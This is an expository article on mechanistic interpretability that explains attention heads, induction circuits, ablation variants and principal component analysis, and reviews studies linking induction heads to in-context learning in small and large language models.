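# Linking in-context behaviour to attention heads with ablation and principal component analysis

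## Attention heads, ablation and principal components

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Training sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes, and after training they stay fixed. The model can still learn from its prompt. For example, given three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, it will usually continue with the French for the fourth. Researchers call this in-context learning, which means an improvement at a task that comes from information in the prompt, with the weights unchanged.

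Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the computations inside such networks. They have often looked for the source of in-context learning in attention heads, the units that move information from one position in the text to another. One of their main tools is head ablation, which involves switching off some heads while the model runs and recording what it can no longer do. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces the method to 2019 experiments by Michel and colleagues, who tested the 144 heads of BERT, an early language model from Google, and found that most of them contributed little. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a much older statistical technique that reduces vectors of thousands of numbers to points on a two-axis plot.

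### Tokens, the residual stream and the two jobs of a head

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A word can be split differently depending on whether a space precedes it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is one token after a space and two ("R", "alph") without one. Experimenters who want to follow a word through the network therefore tend to choose words that are a single token.

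An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta that researchers often use for this work, the list has 4,096 entries. From then on every position in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream. A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, works on this vector in layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads followed by a feed-forward block, and every head and every block computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it. After the last layer the vector at position $i$ is a sum:

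$$x_i^{\text{final}} = e_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} h(x)_i + \sum_{\text{blocks}} m(x)_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the token's embedding, $h(x)_i$ is what a head adds at position $i$ and $m(x)_i$ is what a feed-forward block adds. Components can't overwrite the stream, so they can cancel earlier information only by adding its negative. At the end, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

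The output of an attention layer is a sum of independent contributions, one from each head. Textbooks usually describe it as the stacked results of all the heads multiplied by one large output matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that cutting this matrix into one block per head gives the same sum. An experimenter can therefore remove a single head by deleting its term. This will also change the terms that later layers add, because those layers compute them from a residual stream that lacks the removed head's contribution.

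A head has two jobs, choosing where to attend and determining what to copy from there. For the choice, the head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ and a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ at every position, where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are matrices of trained weights. The attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$ depends on how well the query at $i$ matches the key at $j$:

$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

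where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one over all positions up to $i$, so a head that attends more to one position attends less to the others. For the copying, the head computes a value vector $W_V x_j$ at each position, averages the values with the attention weights, and multiplies the result by its output matrix $W_O$:

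$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

In an attention head, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine the attention pattern, while $W_O W_V$ transforms the vector at the attended position without affecting which position that is. The value vector is short, often 64 or 128 numbers, so a single head copies only a small part of a residual stream that is thousands of numbers wide.

### The induction circuit

In the sequence "apple bird milk sand apple", the next word should be "bird" if the text is repeating itself. To predict this by attention, a head at the second "apple" (position 5) has to attend to "bird" (position 2), because "bird" followed the first "apple". A head in the first layer cannot do this, because its attention weight depends only on the vectors at positions 5 and 2, and at that stage the vector at position 2 contains no information about the word before it.

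Two heads in different layers can solve the problem together:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it. At position 2 it copies information about "apple" into the stream, which now encodes "bird" along with "the word before was apple".
2. In a later layer, an induction head forms its query at position 5 from "apple" and its keys from the "word before" information. The query matches the key at position 2, so the head attends there.
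3. The induction head's value and output matrices copy the identity of "bird" to position 5 and raise the logit of "bird".

Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement in two-layer transformers without feed-forward blocks, and showed that it works on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of ordinary language cannot help. The pair of heads applies the rule that whatever followed this token before will follow it again, so it needs no stored table of which words go together. When the current token has not occurred earlier, the induction heads they studied attend to the first token of the text and do almost nothing. When it has been followed by different tokens, such as "apple bird" once and "apple house" once, a model can spread its probability over them.

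Some papers use "induction head" for both the later head and the whole mechanism. It is safer to use the term only for the later head and to call the pair an induction circuit, because the two kinds of head can behave differently under ablation.

### Scoring heads by their attention

A large model has too many heads to inspect by eye. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 1,024, with 32 in each of its 32 layers. Researchers therefore run the model on an artificial text and compute a score for every head. The text is usually a random sequence of tokens, repeated once, so that the correct place to attend in the second copy is known in advance and only the repetition makes the text predictable.

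The 2026 blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* gives both standard scores for a random sequence of 32 tokens followed by the same 32 tokens again. A token at position $i$ in the second copy occurred before at position $i-32$, and the token after that earlier occurrence is at $i-31$. The induction score is the mean attention to that place:

$$s_{\text{ind}} = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=33}^{64} A_{i,\,i-31}$$

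At position 40, for instance, the earlier occurrence is at 8 and the head earns credit for its attention to 9. The previous-token score is the mean attention one position back, over the whole text:

$$s_{\text{prev}} = \frac{1}{63}\sum_{i=2}^{64} A_{i,\,i-1}$$

Both scores range from 0 to 1, and the post averages each over 32 such sequences. A head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would have an induction score of about 0.02 and a previous-token score of about 0.06 on this text.

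Details differ between research groups. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, use 1,000 common tokens instead of 32 and leave out the last position. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, repeat 25 random tokens four times and measure the previous-token score on ordinary text. The scores form a continuum, with no natural line between induction heads and the rest. Most heads had similar induction scores in the four model families that Bajaj and colleagues examined. The choice of how many heads to count is therefore partly arbitrary, which is one reason to report results for several values.

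A more serious limitation is that both scores measure only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties: it attends to the token that induction would suggest comes next, and its output raises the logit of that token. They measure the second property with a separate copying score, which runs from −1 to 1. One head in their 40-layer model, which takes part in translation between English, French and German, scores 0.85 for attending in the induction pattern but only 0.20 for copying. They suggest that later layers process its output further. A ranking by induction score would put such a head near the top despite its low copying score.

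### Top-k ablation

With a score for every head, the experiment that connects heads to behaviour has five steps.

1. Score all heads, for example with the induction score on repeated random tokens.
2. Rank them and take the top $k$, usually for a series of values of $k$.
3. Run the model on the task of interest and replace the output of those $k$ heads, at every position, with something uninformative.
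4. Measure the change in accuracy, or in the loss (a measure of prediction error), or in some property of the internal vectors.
5. Repeat the run with $k$ randomly chosen heads in place of the top $k$, for several random draws.

The random-head control is needed because removing any heads can damage a network. A drop in accuracy after ablating 32 selected heads means little unless it exceeds the drop from ablating 32 random ones. Experimenters usually exclude high-scoring heads from the random pool. The blog post drew its random heads from outside the top 32 of both its rankings, while Bajaj and colleagues, who ablated from 1 to 300 heads, drew theirs from outside the top 300. Bajaj and colleagues measured the probability that a model assigns to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Ablating 100 random heads raised this probability in every model except one,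 and they suggest that some of these heads normally compete with the induction heads.

High-scoring heads may cluster in certain layers. If removing any heads from those layers does unusual harm, a control that draws random heads from the whole network will not reveal it. Drawing the random heads from the same layers as the top $k$ would fix this problem.

Heads can also be ranked by how much removing them damages the task itself, as Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) do in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. In a one-shot ranking they ablate each head alone, record the drop in accuracy, and take the $k$ heads with the largest drops. In a greedy ranking they find the head whose removal does the most damage, keep it ablated, test all the others again, and continue until they have $k$ heads. For a model with 1,024 heads and $k=5$, the one-shot ranking takes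 1,024 evaluations and the greedy one about 5,000. The extra evaluations are worthwhile when a head matters only once another is gone. Their own method takes fewer evaluations than either, by a factor of up to 50. They ablate random subsets of heads, record the accuracy each time, and use a regression that favours sparse solutions to identify the heads responsible for the drops. This assumes that few heads matter for a given task and that the effects of removing them roughly add up.

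Bair and colleagues ablated five heads chosen this way, which cut performance on the target task, such as school mathematics or writing code, by up to 60% and left performance on unrelated tasks mostly unchanged. The unrelated tasks serve as a second control because ablating some heads, which Bair and colleagues call universal, damages many tasks at once. A researcher who measured only mathematics might mistake one of these for a mathematics head. In the reverse experiment, they kept the task-specific heads and ablated most of the others, and performance was quite poor. The heads were therefore necessary for the task but far from sufficient, and top-k ablation alone can only establish necessity.

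### What to put in a head's place

Step 3 leaves open what the replacement should be. Write $a(x)$ for a head's output on input $x$. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, set out the three common choices:

- Zero ablation replaces $a(x)$ with the zero vector.
- Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output, $\mathbb{E}[a(X')]$, over some set of inputs.
- Resample ablation replaces it with $a(X')$, the head's output on another input picked at random.

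A head's output can be split into a constant part and a part that varies with the input, $a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out that zero ablation removes both parts and mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. Resample ablation keeps $\mu$ and replaces $\delta(x)$ with the variation from another text.

The constant part can matter a great deal. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) repeats interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's example of a head that adds 100 to the residual stream on every input. The head carries no information about the text, but later layers have trained with that 100 in place. Zeroing the head could therefore severely damage the model's performance, whereas mean ablation would change nothing. This argument favours mean ablation as the default, but *Thinking Sparks!* reports that in preliminary experiments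 its feasible variants often failed to separate one group of heads from another. The paper therefore uses zero ablation and treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the behaviour needs the heads "under complete removal". Any replacement can also do harm of its own by feeding later layers a misleading value, which Li and Janson call spoofing.

In studies of in-context learning, what mean ablation removes depends on which prompts the mean is taken over. Suppose a head's output encodes "the task here is translation" whenever the prompt consists of translation examples. The mean over translation prompts will also contain that information, so mean ablation will leave it in place. Averaging over prompts for many different tasks will remove most of it from the mean. The terms "zero ablation" and "mean ablation" can also refer to different operations. Bajaj and colleagues use them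 for interventions on the attention scores, which they set to minus infinity or to their mean, rather than on the head's output.

### Direct effects and effects through later layers

A head can affect the prediction both directly and through later layers. Its output stays in the residual stream until the end, where the unembedding matrix converts it into changes in the logits. Multiplying the head's output by the unembedding matrix gives this direct effect without ablation. The same output also enters the queries, keys and values of every later head and the input of every later feed-forward block. Ordinary ablation, which Olsson and colleagues call full ablation, removes all of these effects.

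Pattern-preserving ablation is a narrower form of ablation. It runs the model once without ablation and saves every head's attention pattern. On a second run, it zeroes the chosen head and forces all the other heads to use their saved patterns. The ablation can then change what later heads copy, but not where they attend. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) compares both versions and finds similar results in its own experiments. The induction circuit shows how the two could differ. In that circuit, a previous-token head alters the keys of the induction head, which changes where the induction head attends. Freezing the patterns would preserve this contribution, so the previous-token head could look dispensable. Its direct effect on the logits could also be small.

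Path ablation is a still finer tool that isolates a single route. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) mean-ablated a group of first-layer heads, saved the output that one second-layer head then produced, and inserted that output into an otherwise normal run. Any change in the prediction had to come from the first-layer heads through that second-layer head.

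### Principal component analysis

Ablation involves changing the model and measuring the result. PCA finds the directions along which a set of vectors from the model differ most, without changing the model.

Suppose there are $n$ vectors of $d$ numbers each. Stack them as the rows of a matrix and subtract from every column its mean, which gives the centred data matrix $X$. The covariance matrix is

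$$C = \frac{1}{n}X^{\top}X$$

and its entries record how much each pair of coordinates varies together. (Many programs divide by $n-1$, which rescales all the variances alike and alters no direction.) For a direction $u$ of length one, the variance of the data along $u$ is $u^{\top}Cu$. The direction with the largest variance is an eigenvector of $C$, a vector that $C$ stretches without turning, so that $Cu = \lambda u$. The eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance along it. The first principal component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, the second has the largest eigenvalue among directions at right angles to the first, and so on. To place a vector on the plot, subtract the mean from it and take its dot product with each of the first two components. The share of the variance that a component explains is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all eigenvalues.

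A small case can be done by hand. Let four words have vectors of two numbers each. Their mean is (4, 2).

| Word | Vector | Centred | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | (6, 3) | (2, 1) | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| bird | (5, 4) | (1, 2) | 2.12 | −0.71 |
| milk | (3, 0) | (−1, −2) | −2.12 | 0.71 |
| sand | (2, 1) | (−2, −1) | −2.12 | −0.71 |

In the centred vectors the squares of the first coordinate add up to 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10, and so do the squares of the second. The products of the two coordinates add up to 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8. Dividing by four gives

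$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 2 \\ 2 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvectors are $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, with eigenvalue 2.5 + 2 = 4.5, and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, with eigenvalue 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. The first component explains 4.5/5 = 90% of the variance, and the second explains 10%. The position of "apple" is $(2+1)/\sqrt{2} \approx 2.12$ on the first component and $(2-1)/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ on the second. "Apple" and "bird" have the same position on the first component, although their vectors differ.

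PCA does not fully determine the axes of such a plot. If $u$ is an eigenvector then so is $-u$, and a program may return either, so a PCA plot and its mirror image are the same result. When two eigenvalues are equal, the axes can also be rotated. For example, if the four words are moved to the corners of a square, with centred vectors (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the covariance matrix has 1 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The variance is then the same in every direction, so any two perpendicular axes can serve as the components, and the square can appear at any angle. When the eigenvalues are merely close, a small change in the data can rotate the axes a long way. Flips and rotations don't change the distances between points in the plane, so distances are safer to compare between plots than positions such as left or right, up or down.

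In work on language models, the rows are often class means. The blog post, for example, takes the residual stream at one late layer of Llama-3.1-8B and averages it over every occurrence of a given word in the last 200 positions of the prompt. Repeating this for 16 words produces 16 vectors of 4,096 numbers, to which PCA is applied. Sixteen centred vectors can vary in at most 15 independent directions, so the top two components always explain at least two fifteenths of the variance, about 13%. Averaging also discards the differences between occurrences of the same word.

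### Need and use

A top-k ablation with a random-head control tests whether a behaviour depends on the ablated heads, though the result can vary with the choice of replacement value and route. PCA cannot show whether the model uses the structure visible in a projection, because it ranks directions by the variance of the vectors, regardless of what later layers do with them. In the example with four words, suppose that the next layer's weights respond only to component 2. An experimenter could then delete component 1 without changing the model's output, even though component 1 has nine tenths of the variance and would dominate any plot. PCA can also produce orderly shapes from random vectors.

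Combining ablation with PCA is not enough to show that a model uses the arrangement seen in a PCA plot. Ablating a head may both lower accuracy and disrupt the arrangement even if no later layer uses it, because the head's single output to the residual stream can support the prediction in one way and affect the plot in another. To test whether the model uses the arrangement, an experimenter has to change the activations along the plotted directions, leave the rest alone, and check whether the predictions change accordingly.

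## Induction heads in small models

Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed that induction heads, or heads that work in a similar way, might account for most of the in-context learning in large language models. To test this, they analysed 34 transformers at many points during training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. Most of the models had one to six layers, and some had no feed-forward blocks, which makes it much easier to isolate the effect of a single head.

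### A score for in-context learning

There are two common ways to measure in-context learning. One is to put a few examples of a task into the prompt and check the model's accuracy on the next case. Olsson and colleagues chose the other, which is to check whether a model predicts ordinary text better as it sees more of it. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Their in-context learning score is

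$$\text{score} = L_{500} - L_{50}$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss on the $n$th token over many texts of 512 tokens. A model that benefits from the extra 450 tokens has a negative score. (The paper flips the sign in places, so "0.4 nats of in-context learning" means a score of −0.4. A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is the natural one.) A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$ times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

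The positions 50 and 500 are somewhat arbitrary, but other choices gave similar results. More surprisingly, every model with at least two layers ended up with a score of roughly 0.4 nats, whether it had two layers or 13 billion parameters. Large models predict better than small ones at every position, but they gain most of that advantage in the first ten tokens. The score only measures improvement between the 50th and 500th tokens, so a model could make much better use of a short prompt without its score changing.

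### Following training with PCA

The models' in-context learning score improved abruptly, from less than 0.15 nats early in training to about 0.4 within a short window. Olsson and colleagues place this window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training data and call it the phase change. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models, which cannot build an induction circuit, never acquired much in-context learning.

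"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" used PCA to track how models' predictions changed during training. The researchers picked one token from each of 10,000 texts and recorded the loss on those tokens at each saved snapshot of each model, giving one vector per snapshot. For the small models, they stacked the vectors from 200 snapshots of each of 12 models into a 2,400 by 10,000 matrix and plotted the rows on the first two principal components, so each model traced a path as it trained. The path turned sharply during the phase change for every model with two or more layers, but not for the one-layer models.

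Each point in this plot represents a whole model at one moment, described by its predictions. The plot contains no information about activations or heads, so it could show when the predictions began to change in a new direction, but not why. To find out what the new direction meant, the researchers examined individual tokens in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. After the phase change, the models were better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had already appeared. They were worse at "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley". An induction circuit would produce both changes, but the increase in errors is stronger evidence because general improvement would not explain it.

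The timing could still be a coincidence of a particular kind. Perhaps the phase change is the moment when a model learns to combine heads in different layers, and induction heads are only one of several mechanisms that this makes possible. Olsson and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They partly addressed it by changing the architecture so that a single layer was enough for induction. In their "smeared key" models, each head $h$ can blend the key at position $j$ with the key one position back:

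$$k_j^h \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + (1-\sigma(\alpha^h))\,k_{j-1}^h$$

Here $\alpha^h$ is a number learned in training, and $\sigma$ maps it to the range from 0 to 1. The blend supplies information about the previous token, which normally requires a previous-token head. With this modification, one-layer models did go through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. Making induction easier was therefore enough to make the improvement happen earlier, although this does not rule out other mechanisms in larger models.

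### Removing one head at a time

The ablations are the most direct evidence. Olsson and colleagues zeroed each head of the small models separately and recomputed the score, mainly with pattern-preserving ablation, in which all attention patterns stay as they were in a normal run. The reason for freezing the patterns is mathematical. Once the attention weights are fixed, a head only averages and multiplies by matrices, so its output is a linear function of its input. In a two-layer model without feed-forward blocks, the final residual stream then expands into separate terms:

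$$x^{\text{final}} = e + \sum_a h_a(e) + \sum_b h_b(e) + \sum_{a,b} h_b(h_a(e))$$

where $e$ stands for the token embeddings, $a$ runs over the heads of the first layer and $b$ over those of the second. The logits are a sum of the same terms, apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation. The first term depends only on the current token and cannot contribute to in-context learning, so all of it has to come from the heads. Ablating a head subtracts exactly those terms that contain it.

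The effects of two heads on the logits before rescaling add up if the heads are in the same layer, but if they are in different layers, adding the effects counts the term $h_b(h_a(e))$ twice, because ablating either head removes it. The loss is also not linear in the logits, so the contributions to the score add up only approximately. Ablations with frozen attention patterns are a fair test of induction heads but a poor test of previous-token heads, which matter mainly because they affect where the induction head attends, and freezing the patterns keeps that fixed.

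In the small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Ablating most of the other heads *increased* in-context learning. The increase follows from how in-context learning is scored, as the loss at an early position minus the loss at a later one. In an invented example, a model has a loss of 3.0 at position 50 and 2.6 at position 500, which is 0.4 nats of in-context learning. Ablating a head that helps with ordinary word prediction might raise the loss to 3.3 at position 50 but only to 2.8 at position 500, where more of the text repeats something earlier and the induction heads can make up for part of the damage. The model now has 0.5 nats of in-context learning, although it predicts worse at both positions. Ablation studies that report this difference should also report the two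 losses.

A second analysis did not depend on the score. For each model, the researchers computed how its 10,000 losses changed between the start and the end of the phase change, and compared this vector with the change in losses caused by ablating each head. Ablating an induction head moved the losses in roughly the opposite direction, as if it undid part of the phase change. The researchers could not explain two exceptions. One head in a six-layer attention-only model had a similar effect without being an induction head, and in a six-layer model with feed-forward blocks, ablating one of the induction heads changed the score in the opposite direction from ablating the others.

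Feed-forward blocks make the results harder to interpret because they respond nonlinearly to the heads' output. Ablating a head might disrupt a block only because the block's input is now unusual, or it might have little effect because the block can use another head's output instead. Ablating one head at a time can also understate the role of two heads that have similar functions. The researchers ran no ablations on their larger models, where there are more heads to remove and each run takes more compute.

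### How the evidence was graded

Olsson and colleagues rated each of their six arguments by model size, and separately for two claims: that induction heads contribute *something* to in-context learning, and that they contribute *most* of it. For the second claim their grades were:

| Line of evidence | Small, attention-only | Small, with feed-forward blocks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
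| Smeared keys shift both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablation | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |
| Induction heads that also do abstract tasks | None | None | Plausibility |
| Reverse-engineering from the weights | Weak, mechanistic | None | None |
| Continuity from small to large models | None | None | Analogy |

Ablation was the only evidence labelled "causal", and it covered only the small models. For the weaker claim, that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning, the researchers rated ablation as strong evidence in both kinds of small model. They also rated reverse-engineering higher for this claim than for the stronger one, as strong evidence in small models and medium in large ones. This makes sense because a circuit that looks for earlier matches and copies what followed must help with some predictions, but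 knowing how it works does not show how much of the total it contributes.

The evidence from abstract tasks consists of a few examples. In a 13-billion-parameter model, one head that passed the test on repeated random tokens also helped to label lines such as "purple snake" by their type (a colour and an animal). It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. Such examples make it plausible, but do not establish, that induction heads do more than literal copying. For large models, the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning was graded medium and correlational at best. The hypothesis can therefore be stated confidently only for small attention-only transformers. The score it rests on is also an average over ordinary text, so it remains unclear which heads matter for few-shot tasks in large models.

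### Does the circuit work as described?

Ablation can show that a head matters without showing how it works. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and his colleagues tested the mechanism in two-layer attention-only models. They replaced the heads' attention with idealised patterns instead of removing the heads. Making the previous-token head attend exactly one position back preserved 99% of its contribution to the loss. For the induction head, a pattern that attended only to the first token and to exact matches preserved about 65%. Allowing it to match on two consecutive tokens raised this by 10 percentage points.

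Causal scrubbing is a more demanding version of this idea. The experimenter states a hypothesis about which information each part of the model uses, then replaces all activations that should be irrelevant under that hypothesis with activations from a randomly chosen text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform about as well as before. This amounts to a resample ablation of everything outside the proposed explanation.

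Researchers applied it to the induction heads of a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They measured the loss after tokens where induction tends to be useful. The loss was 0.160 in the normal model and 0.213 when the induction heads received a different text, so the heads were worth 0.053. The question was how much of this gap each part of the standard account could recover:

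- Taking the values only from the embedding of the attended token recovered 90%.
- Taking the keys only from the previous-token head, and only from what it copied one position back, recovered 79%.
- Taking the queries only from the embedding of the current token recovered 51%.
- Imposing all three restrictions together recovered 35%.

The standard account therefore described these heads poorly, even though the heads clearly mattered. It mainly omitted that the heads used more context to decide where to attend. Letting the queries and keys draw on the last three positions, and accounting for the other first-layer heads, raised the combined figure to 76%. Some of those first-layer heads attended to earlier copies of the current token. In the first layer, a copy has the same embedding as the token itself, so such a head produces nearly the same output as if it attended only to the current position.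 Correcting the queries for this raised the figure to 86%.

This result comes from one small model, but it is a useful warning that the three-step account of "apple" and "bird" can be incomplete. A head can satisfy the definition of an induction head, and matter when ablated, while relying on much more than one previous-token head.

### Do high scores predict large effects?

A head with a high induction score might also be one that the model hardly needs. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to separate a head's score from the model's need for it by training models that should have more induction activity than usual. They trained transformers of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on four kinds of data, using the same amount of compute for each kind at a given size. The baseline data was only natural text. The "induction" data also included snippets of 20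 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. The "anti-induction" data reversed the second copy, and the "balanced" data mixed both types. At the start of training, a snippet came before about half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero.

They then scored the heads on new repeated sequences, zeroed the top 2% in each layer, and compared the result with zeroing the same number of random heads per layer. The test had 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing the first item in a list, with ten examples in each prompt. The table gives the percentage change in average accuracy after ablating the induction heads, then after ablating random heads.

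| Training data | 0.13B | 0.5B | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6 / +17.0 | −14.6 / −4.2 | −19.5 / −4.0 |
| Induction | −4.9 / +7.3 | −10.3 / +3.8 | −14.5 / −2.6 |
| Anti-induction | −5.3 / +5.3 | −8.3 / −1.2 | −12.9 / +0.7 |
| Balanced | −19.2 / 0.0 | −12.5 / 0.0 | −8.7 / −4.0 |

In all twelve comparisons, ablating the high-scoring heads did more harm than ablating random heads from the same layers, which are a good control. The induction score therefore carries information about which heads matter within a model.

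Removing the "top 2%" of heads actually meant removing one head from every layer, because these models have 12, 16 or 24 heads per layer and 2% of each number rounds up to one. This is about 8% of all heads in the smallest models and 4% in the largest. The experiment removed a head even from layers without a real induction head. In the smallest baseline model, only three of the twelve selected heads had a positive induction score.

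The score was a much poorer guide for comparisons between models. At the two smaller sizes, the snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers and slightly increased their number, yet the largest relative drops occurred in the models trained on natural text alone. Sabry and Belz conclude that training can make a mechanism more visible without making the model depend on it. They suggest that the early snippets may have produced several induction heads that can back one another up, but they did not track the heads through training to check this.

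The relative drops make the evidence for this conclusion look stronger than it is. The smallest baseline model answered only 5.3% of the test items correctly before any ablation, so its 22.6% drop is a loss of 1.2 percentage points. At 0.5 billion parameters, the baseline and balanced models lost nearly the same amount, about 1.4 and 1.3 points. Only the 1-billion-parameter models had much accuracy to lose, and the baseline there fell from 20.0% to about 16.1%. But at that size the baseline also had earlier and stronger induction peaks, and twice as many heads with a positive score as the induction-trained model, so the ablation effect was consistent with the induction signature.

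The mismatch between induction scores and the effects of ablation is clearer across model sizes. The highest induction scores were close to 1 in the two smaller sizes and well below 0.5 in the largest, yet among the models trained on natural text, ablation caused a larger relative drop in accuracy at 1 billion parameters than at 0.5 billion. Induction scores are therefore a reasonable way to choose which heads to ablate within one model, but a weak basis for predicting how much accuracy that model will lose.

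## Which heads matter for few-shot tasks in large models

A few-shot prompt contains several solved examples of a task, followed by a new case for the model to solve. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by the loss on ordinary text and ablated heads only in small models, so their experiments did not show which heads large models need for few-shot tasks. Later researchers ablated heads in models of up to 20 billion parameters and disagreed about whether induction heads matter much. Much of the disagreement comes from how they ranked the heads, which tasks they chose and what they measured.

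### Ablating induction heads in two large models

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) studied Llama-3-8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads). They ranked heads by prefix-matching score, which measures how strongly a head attends in the induction pattern on repeated random tokens. They mean-ablated the top 1% and the top 3%, or about 10 and 31 heads in Llama-3-8B. The means came from passages of ordinary English, so they carried no information about the few-shot task. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers, using three separate draws.

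The first set of tasks uses made-up labels, so the model has to learn from the examples what each label means. In the repetition task, letter sequences such as "X H X H" have the label "Foo" and random letters have the label "Bar". In the word-pair task, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". A harder version adds the other two combinations and two more labels. Without examples, both models perform close to chance. The table gives accuracy in per cent with ten examples in the prompt, or 20 examples for the version with four labels.

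| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% ablated | Random 1% | Top 3% ablated | Random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, two labels | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
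| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

In every row, ablating the top heads hurt performance more than ablating random ones. The word-pair results suggest that these heads do more than match identical words. In the version with two labels, Crosbie and Shutova kept examples such as "mango monkey" out of the prompt when the query was "mango shark", so the model could not find the answer by looking up "mango".

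The effect also depends on how many examples the prompt contains. On the word pairs with two labels, ablating the top 1% of heads in Llama-3-8B lowered accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points with ten examples but by 11.0 points with five. This may be because accuracy only measures whether the right label gets the highest probability. With ten examples, the right label may be much more probable than the other, so the model can lose some of its evidence without changing its answer.

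### The same task with different labels

Crosbie and Shutova also tested seven language tasks, where the effect of ablation could depend more on the choice of labels than on the choice of heads. When Llama-3-8B classified the sentiment of film reviews with the labels "Positive" and "Negative", ablating the top 1% of heads reduced its accuracy from 94.6% to 92.5%. With the labels "Foo" and "Bar", the same ablation reduced it from 94.0% to 70.7%, while ablating random heads reduced it by one point. The model can recognise a positive review without any examples, with an accuracy of 92.4%, but it can learn that "Foo" means positive only from the prompt.

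InternLM2-20B, by contrast, lost less than a point on this task even with the made-up labels. But on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, it did depend on these heads when the labels were made up, and its accuracy fell from 80.1% to 61.7%.

The researchers summarised the language results as the percentage of the "ICL benefit" that each ablation removed, where the benefit is the accuracy with ten examples minus the accuracy with none. This percentage can be misleading when the benefit is small. For film reviews with normal labels, Llama-3-8B lost 113% of its benefit, but this was a fall of only 2.5 points, from 2.2 to −0.3. On a task about whether a sentence expresses an opinion, it lost 64%, which was a fall of 14.1 points, from 22.1 to 8.0.

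### Blocking the attention pattern

Ablating a head removes all its functions, including those unrelated to induction. To isolate the induction pattern, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place and blocked part of their attention. In the word-pair tasks, a token could not attend to tokens that had directly followed an earlier token of the same category. For example, an animal often follows a fruit, so a fruit in the query could not attend to earlier animals. Similarly, the final colon could not attend to the labels after earlier colons.

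For Llama-3-8B, blocking the pattern was usually almost as harmful as full ablation. Blocking it in the top 3% of heads reduced accuracy on the repetition task to 58.7%, compared with 51.5% when the heads were ablated. For InternLM2-20B, blocking was more harmful than ablation, with accuracies of 61.2% and 72.5% respectively. This may be because a head's attention weights always sum to one, so a blocked head has to attend somewhere else and copies information from the wrong positions, while an ablated head contributes only its average output.

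Crosbie and Shutova conclude that the heads work mainly through the induction pattern. But blocking attention to the labels would also disable a head that uses the labels for another purpose, such as identifying the task the examples demonstrate.

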